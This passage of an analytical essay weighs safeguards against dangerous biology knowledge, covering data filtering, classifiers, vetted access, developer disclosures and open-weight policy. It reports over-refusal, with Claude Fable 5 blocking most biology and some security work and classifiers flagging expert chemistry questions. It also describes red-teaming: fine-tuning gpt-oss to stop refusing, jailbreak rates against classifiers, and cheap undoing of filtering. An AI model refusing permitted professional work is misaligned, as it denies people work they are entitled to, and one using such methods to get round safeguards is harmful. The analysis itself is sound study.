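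Some of the new commitments depend explicitly on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. If a rival introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. This last commitment could in principle apply to filtering, if a rival showed that filtering worked well at low cost.

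When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action and tests that couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, as well as competition. It added that one company might be unable to achieve some future safeguards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said it was mainly meant to correct design flaws. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that declaring a model to be over the next danger threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A very high safety tax can therefore distort a developer's judgement of how dangerous its model is, as well as its decision about what to do.

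Karnofsky rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a situation like the two-developer example. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In the example, a rival that expected no private benefit from the measure would earn 97 if both developers adopted it and 100 if neither did, so it would refuse an agreement even if it fully trusted the other developer.

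Commentators also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they agree that the collective action problem is real. They worry more that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

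The episode is good evidence that competition can deter a leading developer from paying a very large safety tax. A company that pauses could lose its place in the market, while removing some biology knowledge from a model might only lower its exam score by a few points. Competition didn't stop Anthropic from paying a moderate tax. It kept its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, including its classifiers. It had introduced them alone, at what it calls reasonable cost, and some other companies later adopted similar classifiers.

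### Secrecy about pretraining

An agreement to filter would be hard to check, because developers reveal little about their training data. Biderman blames competition and copyright risk for this secrecy. In an interview for Goldman (2025), *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Biderman said the big companies could certainly filter out dangerous text, "and who knows if they do it". OpenAI had disclosed some filtering, but it also suggested that its datasets were too large for anyone to know what was in them. This irritated Biderman, and *Deep Ignorance* was partly an attempt to prove the company wrong.

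Secrecy weakens two of the incentives in the example. A developer gains little reputation from filtering that nobody can verify, so its private benefit is smaller. Its rivals also can't see whether it has kept its side of an agreement, so they have less reason to keep theirs. Classifiers are easier to check, since anyone with an account can send a test question and see whether it gets blocked.

Biderman's remarks are about what companies disclose, and a company can filter without announcing it. They are therefore better evidence that competition leads companies to hide filtering than that it stops them from filtering. They are also an outsider's opinion about companies' motives, though a well-informed one.

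### Whether customers would leave over one or two points

Researchers have measured only one of the rule's three quantities well: the direct cost of filtering, which in *Deep Ignorance* was less than 1% of the training compute. The argument relies much more on lost sales, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether customers leave when a safety measure lowers a model's score by one or two points. Studies of the market give some indirect evidence.

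Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. On average, a model that scored one point higher had a price about 3.9% higher. Estimates that accounted for other features ranged from 2.9% to 5.2%. If a developer that earns 100 lost one point on the whole index and had to cut its price by 3.9% to keep its customers, it would lose about 4. In the two-developer example, adoption is worthwhile only if lost sales are below 2, so this loss would be enough to deter adoption.

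But removing dangerous biology wouldn't necessarily lower the index by a whole point. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is only one of the eight tests. If they count equally, a one-point drop on MMLU-Pro alone lowers the index by an eighth of a point, which corresponds to about 0.5% of the price. If the two other tests with many science questions also fell by a point each, the figure would be about 1.5%. Both figures are below the threshold of 2, although that threshold comes from invented numbers. The estimate is also rough because it compares different models rather than the same model before and after a loss. The index score by itself explained only about 10% of the variation in log prices.

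Customers often choose models well below the best available. In December 2025, the top model scored above 70 on the index, but 90% of the text that OpenRouter handled went through models scoring about 60 or less. Even for science, the average score was 47. Most of these customers presumably chose a weaker model because it was cheaper, so the figures don't prove that they would do so at the same price. They do suggest that a one-point difference rarely determines which model a customer chooses.

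Customers' habits also protect developers from competition. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models mainly took customers from older versions of Sonnet. A developer would also lose little revenue by passing on the cost of a filter, because in the short run a 1% price rise reduced use by only slightly more than 1%.

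Evidence from consumers is similar. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters preferred answers from models with higher benchmark scores, and knowledge scores mattered for every kind of request. Voters also cared about tone, readability and layout, and strongly disliked tentative or negative answers. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after launching the more capable GPT-5, because many users preferred its style. Over-refusal may therefore drive away more consumers than a small loss of knowledge would, since a refusal is more likely to disappoint them than a missing fact about virology.

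These averages are weak evidence about biologists, because about half of recent OpenRouter use was for programming and its customers are mostly app developers. A drop in capability that almost all customers ignore could still make a model useless to a vaccine laboratory. If life-science customers provided 4% of a developer's revenue and half of them left, the developer would lose 2% of its revenue, just enough to cancel the gain from adopting in the example. Lost sales from removing biology knowledge probably depend much more on a few specialist customers, and whether the developer can offer them an unrestricted version, than on the average score.

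### What a developer might gain

One objection to the economic argument is that the private benefit may be larger than pessimists assume, because business customers may prefer a safer model. When the AI company Cohere raised $500 million in August 2025, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Goldman that customers' recognition of its "security-first approach" was driving its growth. Gomez had an incentive to say this while announcing new funding, and by "security" he probably meant protecting customers' data more than removing virology. Still, a bank or a law firm has almost no use for knowledge about pathogens, so even a slight preference for a safer supplier among such customers could give developers a reason to remove it.

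A scandal could also be very expensive. Askell and colleagues list damage to reputation, lawsuits and burdensome regulation among the consequences of releasing an unsafe product. In the example, a measure that removed a 5% chance of losing three years' earnings would be worth 15, slightly too little to justify adopting it alone. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would be worth only 0.3. Nobody knows the real probability, and investigators might never trace an attack to a particular model. There are no measurements for this part of the argument, so confident claims that developers gain too little from safety, or enough, are mostly guesses.

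Some safety measures improve the product. Most people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to accept that it was worse at translation and reading. Removing dangerous knowledge rarely improves a model so visibly. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models became slightly better at general subjects, but few customers would notice. This may be one reason developers adopted training on human preferences faster than knowledge removal.

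Many people at AI companies also care about the consequences of their work. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", partly because burdensome measures with small benefits make colleagues hostile to safety in general. This standard favours removing dangerous knowledge if a filter works with a low safety tax, but weighs against removal if the tax is high.

### Whether common rules serve incumbents

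If competition is the obstacle, the natural remedy is a rule that binds every developer. In the example, neither developer would then lose sales to the other, and both would earn 102. Companies could also agree on a rule among themselves, although Askell and colleagues' examples suggest that this works better when a regulator supports it. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation body can rely on a government commission to impose penalties, and it has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which lacks that support.

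Critics suspect that large developers have another motive for wanting common rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A rule can favour large companies even if it costs every developer the same amount. If compliance costs 3, a company that earns 100 loses 3% of its earnings, while one that earns 10 loses 30%.

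How much the rule burdens small and open-weight developers depends on which safeguards it requires. The computing needed for filtering grows with the size of the training run, so a small developer spends less on it, and it can reuse published code such as that from *Deep Ignorance*. The cost of a department that vets users is closer to fixed. A rule that required classifiers would be even harder on open-weight developers, who can't make their users run them, but they could comply if the rule accepted filtering instead.

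The evidence about motives is mixed. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability in 2025, yet their share of OpenRouter use fell from 45% in August to 25% in December. The cheaper models weren't yet taking over that market, though the figures are now a year old. Anthropic's policy recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Soon after the February change, Williams and Freund criticised the company for doing too little to promote regulation when it had itself argued that it couldn't act alone.

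A company's support for common rules doesn't show its motive. A developer that wanted to adopt a safety measure but feared losing customers would ask for a rule, and so would one that wanted to burden its rivals. The details of the proposal are more informative, especially whether it exempts small developers and lets companies choose the cheapest measure that works.

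## Whether classifiers and restricted access cost less

Developers that don't rely on removing knowledge say that other safeguards give more protection for a smaller safety tax. Wei, one of the lead researchers behind Anthropic's classifiers, made that argument for them. He knows the classifiers well but is not neutral. The published figures mostly support him for the average customer. They look much worse for a biologist or a security tester, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect.

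### How a classifier safeguard works

Anthropic calls the written rules behind its classifiers a constitution. The one for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, then translate and paraphrase them for variety. They fine-tuned two language models on these examples to serve as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold.

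The output classifier runs while the main model is still writing, so the user can start reading at once. This keeps the delay small, so the main drawbacks are the extra computing and wrongly blocked requests.

A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype so cautious that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, too high a rate for a commercial product. They then expanded the list of harmless content and adjusted the thresholds. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7%. Fewer than 5% of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against it, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers.

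The 0.38-point increase represents 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With a count that small, the true increase could easily be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The figure also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used rules that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

### The cheaper successor

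A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that costs far less to run. It screens every exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's own activations:

chance that the exchange is harmful = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. The main model has already calculated h, so the probe adds almost no computation. On an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

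The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system blocks an exchange only if a weighted average of their scores is high enough. The table compares this system with the earlier designs in the same paper. "Serious weaknesses" are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the testers' forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Requests refused (%) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
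|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper, but the figures come from different classifiers and different traffic. Within the table, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the systems that used more compute refused less than the final one. The probe may be the reason, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The counts behind the last column are also small. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, so its lead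 over the two middle designs could be luck.

The saving in computing is much clearer. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests, the final system adds about 3.5% of that, or 0.8%. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added about the same share, 0.83%, to the computing needed for training. A filter is run once per pretraining run and a classifier on every request, so the two would need about the same amount of computing if a model used as much in service as in training. Both amounts are small, so computing is no longer a good reason to prefer one to the other.

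Staff are probably the larger expense. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

### What an average refusal rate hides

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible. In a million requests it means

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500 blocked requests

Some of the 500 blocked requests are presumably dangerous, so fewer than 500 are mistakes. But the blocks aren't spread evenly across users. Suppose professional biologists send 10,000 of the million requests and receive 400 of the 500 blocks.

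| | Requests | Blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

If each request from a biologist has an independent 4% chance of being blocked, a biologist who sends 30 requests in a day has a 71% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.96³⁰). Anyone else who sends 30 requests has about a 0.3% chance.

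The split in this example is invented, but Sharma and colleagues measured something similar in chemistry. Their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. That made them about 17 times as likely to flag an expert's question as a student's. Those classifiers date from early 2025 and targeted chemical weapons, so chemists were bound to be the most affected. The rate for current systems could be quite different.

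General over-refusal benchmarks are of limited help here. XSTest and the larger OR-Bench test harmless prompts that sound harmful, but these are mostly requests an ordinary user might make, so a classifier could pass both and still make a model useless to a virologist.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 73 harmless science questions, worded as a novice might word them. Claude wrongly blocked three (about 4%), which concerned storing protein samples and general bacterial growth. The other two models produced no such clear refusals. Because the sample is small, Claude's true rate for questions like these could be from about 1% to 12%.

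Richter also reports that ChatGPT "overmoderated" more than half the questions, but this finding is much weaker. An answer counted as overmoderated if its text contained no numbers, such as times, temperatures or volumes, even though the questions didn't ask for any. A short, qualitative answer would therefore count as overmoderated even if no safeguard had affected it. ChatGPT often supplied an informative picture as well, which the count left out.

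The largest known case of over-refusal in 2026 was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company set Claude Fable 5 to block almost all biology requests at launch. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a performance tax that fell on biologists to avoid a time-to-deployment tax.

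The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis met a fallback or refusal on roughly 8–9% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones. A medical physicist complained that the model was unusable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in the job. Another user reported that a question about how mosquitoes transmit malaria was blocked. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Up to 5% of sessions therefore had at least one, which is far above 0.05% of requests, partly because a session can contain many requests and partly because Fable's classifiers cover much more than weapons.

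Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. By August it had rewritten the biology constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If both reductions apply to the same mix of requests, biology blocks are down to about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6).

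When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Fable 5.1 then reduced interventions by around 60% per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60%. All these figures come from Anthropic and mostly count blocks, whether or not they were mistaken. Blocks would also fall if a classifier simply became more lenient, though Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's.

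The looser restrictions on biology mostly helped students, patients and doctors. In August, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and also blocks penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

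### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic offers those professionals restricted access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version of the same model with looser rules for their field. GRAM would be a finer version of this approach, because it would remove the knowledge itself from the public model.

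The pair makes it possible to measure the safety tax on one frontier model by subtracting one score from the other, which is unusual. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on programming rather than hacking, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a substantial tax of 5.1 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. That gap of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from noise, since the standard error on the test was about 4 points per model in September.

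Both scores are averages over many tasks that never trigger a safeguard. For a biologist, the more relevant score is that of Opus 5, the model that takes over when a biology question is blocked. It scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science in September, 46 points below Mythos 5.2. The test covers several sciences and the scores come from different rounds, so the gap in biology alone could be larger or smaller. But a researcher whose serious questions all go to Opus 5 still loses far more than 0.7 points.

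Some of these researchers may switch to a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% on the same test, though OpenAI also makes biologists apply for access to some of its biology capabilities.

### Who pays for vetting

The developer pays for reviewing applications. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company vets exempt users by hand, checking whether an organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. Exempt organisations' credentials could leak, so Anthropic also hires outside firms to look for leaked ones. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same per token, so Anthropic either absorbs these expenses or spreads them over all its customers.

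Applying for restricted access takes time, and users give up some privacy. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may then request more documents. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some security customers are exempt. A company with an unpatented drug might reasonably hesitate to share data on these terms.

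Restricted access is hardest on people who can't get in. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for the work. Even established laboratories had to wait. Fable 5 came out in June, and Anthropic was still enrolling its first life scientists in August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic has since expanded both verification programmes.

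A developer can avoid some vetting by offering a dangerous ability only inside a narrow product. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2 and scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. Business customers can use it without joining the cybersecurity programme. An equivalent for virology is harder to imagine, because the useful product is often the knowledge itself.

### The options side by side

The table shows the size of each loss and who bears it, because an average can hide a loss. The figures come from different models, tests and years, so readers can't use them to rank the options.

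| Measure | Who loses capability | Measured loss | Can the developer update it? | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Every user, mainly in neighbouring subjects | 0.1 to 1.7 points on MMLU in *Deep Ignorance*; up to a 67% compute penalty in neighbouring subjects in Shilov and colleagues' small model | Removing more means pretraining again; adding knowledge back is cheaper | Yes, until someone retrains the model on the missing text |
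| Removable parts | Users without special access, mainly in neighbouring subjects | 5.2 points on MMLU with REX | Switching a part on or off is easy; adding a subject takes more training | Partly; ordinary fine-tuning undid about 60% of REX's removal |
| Unlearning | Every user | 1 point on MMLU with RMU; half the score on a reasoning test with PALU | Yes, with new tuning each time | Poorly; a little retraining often restores the knowledge |
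| Refusal training | Every user | From almost nothing to 31 points on reasoning tests | Yes, with more fine-tuning | Poorly; further training can undo it |
| Classifiers | Users whose requests resemble dangerous ones | 0.05% of requests refused by a weapons classifier; 8–9% of test tasks affected at Fable 5's launch | Yes, often within 1 to 10 days | No |
| Classifiers with restricted access | Professionals without approval | 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Fable 5.1); 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench-Science (Fable 5.2) | Yes, by changing the rules or the list of approved users | No |

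Customers who never use a model for biology or security lose very little from either a good filter or a good classifier, and these numbers don't show which is better for them. Both methods seem to do less damage than the harsher forms of unlearning and refusal training, which made models worse at unrelated work. A vetted biologist does better with Mythos than with a single filtered model, because Mythos still has the knowledge.

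The comparison is much closer for a biologist without approval. Wei objected that broad filtering would take a wide range of biology away from scientists, and Fable's classifiers do much the same to anyone outside the programme. Anthropic says that classifiers and refusal training are hard to make robust without degrading performance on harmless requests. Entanglement is a problem for classifiers as well as filters, because the same question can have a dangerous or a legitimate purpose. The classifier's advantage is that Anthropic could correct it within about two months of launch, without retraining Fable.

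Nobody has shown which option gives more protection relative to its drawbacks, either. Classifier studies count successful attacks and filtering studies count correct exam answers, with no accepted way to convert one into the other.

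## What developers have adopted, and what rules require

Wei's explanation for why developers avoid removal and the economic explanation predict different behavior. If developers avoid removal because it protects too little to justify its drawbacks, they should still use it where those drawbacks are small or where no other safeguard works. Open-weight models meet both conditions. A filter can add less than 1% to the training compute, and anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals.

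If developers avoid removing dangerous knowledge because they would lose customers to rivals, we would expect few to remove it even from open-weight models. Users can cheaply replace one such model with another, so a developer whose model scores slightly worse has good reason to worry about losing them.

These predictions are hard to check because developers publish little about their training data. A developer that doesn't mention removing dangerous knowledge may still have done it. The omission is stronger evidence against removal in a document meant to show that a model is safe, because a company would normally list every measure that helps. It could easily leave a filter out of a one-paragraph description of its training data.

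### OpenAI

The clearest case of removal in a widely used model is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In their model card, OpenAI writes that it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it reused from GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a closed model, so OpenAI had already done some filtering for a model that it could also protect with classifiers. It hasn't said precisely what the filters removed, how much text they removed or how well they worked.

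OpenAI also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did about equally well on general tests. The researchers expected o4-mini, once trained to stop refusing, to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it didn't. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

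This is weak evidence against filtering, because the comparison tests only the halving. By Marosi and Antal's formula for partial filtering, halving should have little effect. A model that is right 90% of the time with all the relevant examples and 20% of the time with none would still be right about 82% of the time with half of them. The two models may also have differed in other ways that hid a small effect. Wallace and colleagues add that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, although the same would be true if OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered.

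The main evidence behind OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was a simulated attack. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to pretrain a comparable model. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to use a web browser and to solve biology problems, including finding errors deliberately added to laboratory protocols.

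The resulting model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. On four outside tests from SecureBio, run with web browsing, the altered gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only slightly to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. They hadn't given the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

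This reasoning weakens the case for any one developer to remove dangerous knowledge. If an attacker can download an equally capable model that still has the knowledge, removing that knowledge from gpt-oss prevents little harm. Even a developer that cared only about safety would then have little reason to accept a large safety tax alone.

OpenAI discloses less about its newer closed models. The description of training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering but gives only one specific purpose, reducing personal information. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to filtering for "quality and safety" without mentioning weapons. OpenAI may have kept the GPT-4o filters or dropped them. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI allows only trusted organisations to use Astra's full biology and cybersecurity capabilities, so a good deal of dangerous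 ability remains despite any filtering.

### Anthropic

Anthropic reportedly filtered some weapons-related text from Claude Opus 4's training data, but the company's main accounts of the model's safeguards don't confirm this. The system card mentions only general cleaning and filtering of the training data. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and vetted access as protections against misuse. A longer report on the same safeguards adds refusal training but doesn't list data filtering or unlearning.

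Those reports are where a reader would most expect to see a filter mentioned. Anthropic may not have used one, may have thought its effect too small to count, or may have left it out of the redacted public version.

The test results are inconclusive. Claude Opus 4 was better than its predecessor at many biology tasks, but it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two earlier Claude models each beat them on 18. A filter might explain why general biology improved and weapons knowledge did not, but the scores differ by only one question, and Anthropic considers the test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

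Later publications suggest that filtering was mainly a research project. Chen and colleagues trained experimental models for their August 2025 report and didn't say that any released Claude model was trained the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had "explored" filtering and called it a blunt instrument. Its page on Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions data cleaning and filtering only in general terms, as Anthropic has done for other models, and gives the removal of duplicates as an example. Together with Wei's post, this makes it unlikely that filtering contributes much to the safety of current Claude models, though Anthropic may still do some.

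Wei acknowledged that filtering would still help if someone stole a closed model's weights. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic judged this kind of theft unlikely because of its security controls. A company with less confidence in its security would have a stronger reason to filter.

### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google and Meta have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but only in general terms. Google's technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, describes the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards as low. Filtering could be the reason, but so could size, since the largest of them has only 27 billion parameters. Google didn't compare the models with unfiltered versions. In its model card for the closed Gemini 2.5, Google mentions "safety filtering" without saying which subjects it covers.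 Neither company has disclosed whether it uses unlearning on dangerous knowledge.

Among Chinese developers, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, although O'Brien found the results weak. Shanghai AI Laboratory went further with Safin-1.5, whose public version lacks the removable experts that hold biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Its method, REX, also uses unlearning to target what remains of that knowledge.

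DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develop the big commercial model families DeepSeek and Qwen, have shown no comparable public effort. Jin and colleagues found that the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 83.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before they altered it, which suggests that any filtering Alibaba did of the training data left most of this knowledge in place. Computing cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for Chinese developers, because some of them already filter political material and could add weapons-related terms to the same process.

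Outsiders can't tell from test scores alone which developers filter their training data. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but on most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, at least one of the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

| Developer and model | What the developer removed | Published effect of the removal | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
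| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open-weight) | Hazardous biosecurity text; half of several biology datasets | None for the filter; no clear effect from the halving | Not mentioned in its account of the training |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Not disclosed beyond filtering for "quality and safety" | None | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (closed) | Reportedly some weapons-related text; not listed among its safeguards | None | Not listed among its safeguards |
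| Google, Gemma 3 (open-weight) | Unsafe content, in general terms | None; Google describes weapons-related knowledge as low | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Llama (open-weight) | Harmful content, in general terms | None | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Some hacking ability | Results on its own benchmarks | Unclear |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Safin-1.5 (public version) | Biology and cybersecurity knowledge in removable experts | Tests of the same method on other models | Part of the method |
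| Alibaba, Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed |

### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, made open weights a political issue in the United States. It alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

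On 24 July, technology companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Google and OpenAI signed, although they, like Anthropic, depend on selling access to closed models.

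Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement of the company's position that it had never advocated such a ban. He considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing against terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

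Amodei thinks open-weight models can be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails are hard to apply and a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case.

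He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants the tests to establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the risk. He wrote that "there may be promising methods" for making open-weight models safer, and cited AE Studio and Anthropic's work on removable modules.

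AE Studio (2026) publicised the citation in a press release and called the research "a Promising Method" in the headline, omitting Amodei's "may". The company also stated that removing the dangerous modules leaves everything else a model can do intact. This overstates the results, because GRAM slightly lowered the models' general performance. Amodei's sentence shows that the head of a leading developer takes removal seriously for open-weight models, but he did not promise to use it in Anthropic's own models.

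Mandatory testing could change a developer's incentives without requiring any particular method. If a model that fails can't be released, a developer may have to remove dangerous knowledge to enter the market, and every rival would face the same requirement. Whether removal would be enough to pass depends on how determined an attacker the test assumes. Wallace and colleagues allowed for millions of dollars of computing, while Maiwald and colleagues estimated that an attacker with suitable text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. A test that assumes an attacker with millions of dollars might fail a filtered model too, and its developer would have gained nothing by filtering. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means that China would have to take part.

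### What the rules ask for

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, hundreds of times as many as were used to train one *Deep Ignorance* model. It exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

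The Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must consider whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and choose safeguards robust enough for the way they release it, for example against hostile fine-tuning. Its examples of safeguards include training-data filtering, classifiers, refusal training and staged access. An open-weight developer can't enforce classifiers or take back access, so the code may in practice lead it to remove dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.

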